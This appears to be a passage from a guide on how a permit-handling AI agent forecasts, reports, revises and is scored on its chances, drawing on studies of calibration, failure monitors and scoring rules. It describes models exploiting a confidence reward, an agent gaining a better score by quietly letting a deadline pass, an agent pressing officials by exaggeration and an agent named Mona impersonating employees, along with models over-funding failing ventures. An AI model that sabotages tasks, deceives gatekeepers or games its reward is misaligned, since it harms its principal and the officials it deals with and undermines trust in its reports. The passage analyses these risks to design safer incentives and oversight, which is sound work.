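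The agent should work out the speeds of approvals and refusals from dated records and correct them for pending cases, as it did for waiting times. The speed of refusals will usually be the less reliable of the two. Only six of the 30 applications in the café's register failed, and if between one and three of those six had ended within eight weeks, the 63% could be anywhere from 59% to 71%. At week 16, the agent should start again from 80% and use the shares of approvals and refusals that take longer than twelve weeks. Applying the eight-week shares again to the 63% would count the same eight weeks of silence twice.

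Before drawing any conclusion from the office's silence, the agent should check that the office has the application and the fee. If the review period never began, the silence is not evidence about the decision, and the agent can fix the problem.

### When to send a new report

The principal doesn't need a message every time the figure moves by a point. The agent should send a new report when:

- a gatekeeper approves, refuses or asks for a correction
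- a date passes by which most approvals would have arrived
- the agent discovers an approval missing from its list
- a rule, a fee or the official handling the case changes
- the principal changes the plan, the budget or the deadline
- the new estimate would change a decision the principal can still make

Each report should give the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change, so that the principal can check the reasoning. For example, an agent could write, "The chance of a planning permit by week 22 has fallen from 72% to 42% because the office usually approves within eight weeks."

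Some changes in an agent's estimate are only noise. When Murphy ran a forecasting agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro several times on the same prediction-market questions, its answers typically varied by about nine percentage points. The variation fell to three points when the agent kept a structured note of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. The note also made forecasts more accurate with two Gemini models, but not with GPT-5.4. A café agent should keep such a note between messages, and shouldn't report a five-point change unless it can name the event that caused it.

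Models can also react too little. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and later news stories to compare how far models and a crowd of human forecasters moved their forecasts. The models often moved in the right direction, but much too little. They had at most eight billion parameters, and the crowd may have reacted to something other than the chosen story, so the result only suggests that today's agents might do the same. Asking a model to guess the inputs to Bayes' rule may not fix this. When Murphy tried it, the forecasts were less accurate than when the model revised its own probability directly. The café agent, however, can count those inputs in a register instead of guessing them.

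The principal can check an agent's revisions over many projects. In the example, 62 of 100 applicants have an answer by week 12, and the other 38 have a 63% chance of approval. If approvals count as 100% and refusals as 0%, the average across all 100 is still 80%. An honest estimate can fall in any one project, but if an agent's estimates fall on average during the wait, its first estimates were too high.

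### Setting a stopping rule in advance

At some point the principal may do better to give up than to keep paying rent. The comparison should include only what can still change. If success gains *G*, a later failure loses *L* and stopping today loses *S*, continuing pays on average when

p × G − (1 − p) × L > −S, or p > (L − S) / (G + L)

Suppose the principal signed the ordinary lease on the day the agent filed. With the earlier costs, stopping after eight weeks loses €22,000, a refusal after 20 weeks loses €40,000, and success gains €40,000. Continuing then makes sense if the chance of opening on time is above 18,000 / 80,000, or 22.5%, although signing the lease needed a 50% chance. If the food authority has registered the café and the tables still have a 75% chance of approval in time, the chance of opening on time is 0.75 × 42%, or about 32%. Continuing loses about €15,000 on average,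 which is less than the certain €22,000 loss from stopping.

The threshold is lower because stopping no longer gets that money back. After twelve weeks, with another €4,000 of rent paid but no staff hired, stopping loses €26,000 and the threshold drops to 14,000 / 80,000, or 17.5%. The principal should agree to these thresholds before signing, because people who have already put in months of work may want to defend it.

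A small change in the situation can make a model keep funding a bad investment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. When the model decided alone and its first investment had gone badly, it gave that division an average of only $4.65 million of the next $20 million. When two models discussed the choice as equals, 99.2% of the trials ended with more money for the failing division. In another version, the model played an executive whose reputation and finances depended on that division, and gave it 69% of the budget. The executive scenario was extreme, but two agents that have spent months on a café could easily end up discussing a similar choice as equals.

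Models also don't reliably detect that their own work is failing. For the BAGEN test, Lin and colleagues recorded five models working in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that needed searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run, asking the model at every turn how much more budget it would need or whether success had become impossible. In failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

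The warnings that did come were still worth acting on. Stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models' cost ranges were poor. After Lin and colleagues trained a small model to predict cost ranges, its ranges contained the true remaining cost 47% of the time in the puzzle, 57% on search questions and 79% in the warehouse. Even a trained agent's range may therefore be a bad basis for a spending limit.

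Doubts stated halfway through are a weak sign of failure in long research tasks too. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step. Halfway through, confidence was higher for a successful run than for a failed one no more than 60% of the time on average, compared with 85% at the end. The models kept switching lines of search, so their early confidence was often about one they later dropped. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests, falling confidence was no better a guide, and judgements of finished code barely beat chance, so the 85% may not carry over to other work. Li and colleagues got better results by restarting runs that ended with low confidence than by intervening midway. For the café, that suggests checking the finished application just before filing it, when the agent can still redo it for free.

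A separate monitor can detect failure earlier. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from a model's internal activity after the first round of interaction, and let the user choose what share of eventually successful runs the monitor must allow to continue. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models on the text of past coding runs. They set the stopping threshold in advance so that it would have ended at most 5% of a set of past successful runs.

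On one set of software repairs by GPT-5.6 Luna, this monitor kept 99% of the successes and cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On a harder set, it cut the cost by 24% but kept only 72% of the successes, far below the 95% target. A monitor must also be cheap to run. Claude Opus 5 was the best at spotting failing runs, but using it to watch Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the cost per solved task by 35% because each check was expensive.

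Losing 28% of successes can be acceptable when each success is one software repair among hundreds, but it would be a poor trade-off for a principal with only one café. The agent can still use the same method to test a proposed rule against past approvals. In the earlier timetable, a fifth of approvals took 20 weeks, so a rule to give up after 12 weeks without a reply would have abandoned all of those applications.

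### Recording every forecast

Whether the café opens or not, the principal can use the result to judge the agent's next estimate, but only if the agent saved its forecast before anyone knew the answer. Part of a record might look like this:

| Date of forecast | Event | Chance | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | Change-of-use permit by week 22 | 72% | 30 past applications and their waiting times | Granted in week 17 |
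| Week 12 | The same | 42% | Eight weeks without an answer | Granted in week 17 |
| Week 4 | Permit for outdoor tables by week 26 | 70% | Citywide rate and waiting times | Pending |
| Week 5 | A second café opens within 26 weeks | 25% | Similar projects | Principal declined |

The record should also name the model and its version, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the record later. A system outside the agent's control can date and lock each entry.

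The record should include pending cases because the slow ones may be the most likely to fail. A deadline makes them easy to score, while a forecast without one can stay open for years. If the street authority hasn't answered by the end of week 26, the agent records the permit for the tables as a failure, even if it arrives in week 30.

Projects that the agent or the principal declined usually have no result to score, but leaving them out of the record would hide how the scored projects were selected. If principals go ahead only when an agent gives high odds, the scored projects will include many that it overrated and exclude those it underrated. Even an agent with no overall bias will then look overconfident.

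The principal should decide beforehand which forecasts to score. Otherwise, an agent that updates every day can improve its average score by adding dozens of safe forecasts just before the answer arrives. It is fairer to score the estimate made at filing and one or two later estimates made on fixed dates.

A single result can make a sensible revision look like a mistake. In the record above, the first forecast earns a Brier score of 0.08 and the revised one 0.34, because the permit was granted. But across all applicants who had heard nothing after eight weeks, the revised forecast of 42% would average 0.24 and the original 72% would average 0.33.

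### How many results the principal needs

If an agent gives *n* independent forecasts with the same probability *p* and is perfectly calibrated, the share that succeeds has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 25 forecasts at 80%, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.16 / 25), or 8 percentage points. A calibrated agent would usually see between 16 and 24 of the 25 succeed, which is within two standard errors of 80%. A principal who counts 17 successes, or 68%, therefore can't tell whether the agent is overconfident by 12 points or was unlucky. Narrowing the two-standard-error margin from 16 points to 5 would take about 250 forecasts.

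Scoring each approval gives much faster feedback than scoring whole cafés. At four approvals per café and 26 weeks per project, 25 results take about three years to collect instead of twelve and a half. Separate scores also show where the errors are. An agent may predict planning offices well and landlords badly, which a single failed opening wouldn't reveal.

The four results are worth less than four independent ones, because one council or one bad drawing can affect several. If each project supplies *m* results with an average correlation *r*, then *n* results are worth about

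n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If each project needs four approvals and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 100 results give about as much information as 62 independent ones. A project may also produce fewer than four results, because an agent that stops after the first refusal never learns how the remaining approvers would have decided. The agent should mark those forecasts as unresolved. If its 75% forecast for the tables assumed that the planning permit would be granted, a refusal of that permit is not evidence against the forecast.

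The principal also has to score forecasts for whole projects. An agent could be perfectly calibrated on every approval it listed and still always forget the permit for the extractor fan. The principal would catch that mistake only by scoring the forecast for the opening itself.

### Correcting the next estimate

Once the record shows a steady error, a formula can correct later forecasts. *Platt scaling* replaces a stated probability *p* with

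c × p^a / (c × p^a + (1 − p)^a)

*a* and *c* are the values that would have made the past forecasts fit their outcomes best. If both are 1, the forecasts stay the same. An *a* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, an *a* below 1 moves them towards 50%, and a *c* below 1 lowers them all.

Suppose an agent gave many permits an 80% chance of success, and 60% of them succeeded. With *a* kept at 1, a *c* of 0.375 turns 80% into 60%. It also turns 90% into 77% and 50% into 27%, so the size of the correction varies with the estimate, unlike subtracting 20 points from everything. The principal should check whether the record supports those other corrections.

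Forecasting systems have needed the opposite correction. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that its system hedged too much towards 50%. Setting *a* to √3, about 1.73, and *c* to 1 turns 80% into 92%. This correction lowered the system's Brier score on ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It would make the overconfident permit agent's forecasts worse, raising the score on those 80% forecasts from 0.28 to 0.34.

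The benefit also depends on the model. Murphy saw small gains from Platt scaling with Kimi K2.5 but no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correction fitted to one kind of question may also help less with another. Alur and colleagues got a score of 0.1071 (lower is better) when they fitted their correction to the same kind of questions they tested it on, but 0.1104 when they fitted it to a different collection, which lost about half the improvement.

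A permit agent will face such changes regularly. If its developer replaces the model with one whose 80% forecasts succeed 80% of the time, the old correction will wrongly lower those forecasts to 60%. If the planning office becomes stricter, a correction fitted to its lenient years will leave the forecasts too high. After either change, the principal should keep the old results separate and compare them with the new ones before applying the formula. Fitting two numbers to only 25 results is risky even without such a change, so it is safer to fit only *c* and move it partway towards the fitted value.

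### Training a model to be calibrated

Developers can also reward a model for accurate confidence during training. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first found that a model's confidence depended on its tools. On general knowledge questions, a small model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training with web search. On a mathematics test, the same model's confidence in its wrong answers fell from 97% to 87% after training with tools that ran code. Code can return an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns results. An agent that researches a permit by reading web pages could likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

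They then trained models with this reward, in which the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = result − (confidence − result)²

For the smallest model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 53 percentage points to 9, but accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%. Under this reward, any answer given with zero confidence earns 0, whether it's right or wrong. Xuan and colleagues think the model learned to exploit this by giving wrong answers with low confidence. A larger model's accuracy rose on the same questions, so the loophole doesn't always reduce accuracy.

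Their own reward closes the loophole by giving every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. The smallest model's accuracy then rose slightly to 46%, and its calibration gap was 30 points, which is much better than 53 points but far worse than the 9 points reached with the flawed reward. These models were small and answered short questions with known answers, so the results may not apply to permits.

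### When the score changes what the agent does

The simplest way for an agent to get a good score is to choose easy work. An agent that correctly gives food registration a 95% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.05, while one that correctly gives outdoor tables a 75% chance has 0.19. The principal should therefore choose the tasks, or compare each agent's score with that of a forecaster that gives the base rate for the same cases, a score neither of these agents would beat.

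More seriously, the Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the result. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956. The café agent violates this assumption because it also writes the applications. Suppose it gives the café a 40% chance. If it keeps working, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it quietly lets a deadline pass, the café fails for certain and the score is 0.4², or 0.16, which is better. Giving up improves the expected score whenever the forecast is below 50%.

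Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) saw the same danger in a company's internal prediction market, where a bet that a product won't be released on time gives an employee a reason to sabotage it. They studied scoring rules that don't reward such behaviour. For the café agent, the principal can add a bonus *B* for success and subtract the Brier score. If the agent has forecast *p* and has a real chance *r* of succeeding, trying instead of giving up changes its expected reward by

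r × (B − 1 + 2p)

If the agent loses nothing by trying, a bonus above 1 makes this positive for every forecast. The reward that hurt accuracy in the training experiment used the same formula with a bonus of exactly 1, so a model that reported zero confidence gained nothing by getting the answer right.

The forecast can also affect the result without any sabotage. A principal who reads 40% may stop preparing documents, which makes failure more likely. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that when predictions influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally isn't the forecaster's honest belief. In their simulations, reports were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no events, they showed how to design scores that bring this error close to zero if the forecast's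 influence is limited. A simpler way for a principal to reduce that influence is to ask for separate forecasts, such as one if they sign within two days and another if they take two weeks.

Paying a bonus for success creates a different temptation. An agent that has forecast a 90% chance of approval can improve its score and earn the bonus by pressing the gatekeeper. It may send the official daily emails, exaggerate the café's local support or hide the narrow end of the pavement. Mona impersonated employees with no known scoring rule encouraging it to do so. Adjusting the Brier score would not prevent such behaviour, because an approval would count as a success however the agent obtained it. The principal needs to set separate limits on what the agent may send, have a person check its messages to officials, and give no credit for an approval won by deception.

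A separate forecaster that can't contact the gatekeeper or change the application has fewer ways to distort the result. The principal can score the forecaster on its forecasts and judge the acting agent on the quality and honesty of its work. The acting agent should still give its own estimate, but its pay or training reward shouldn't depend on whether that estimate proves accurate.
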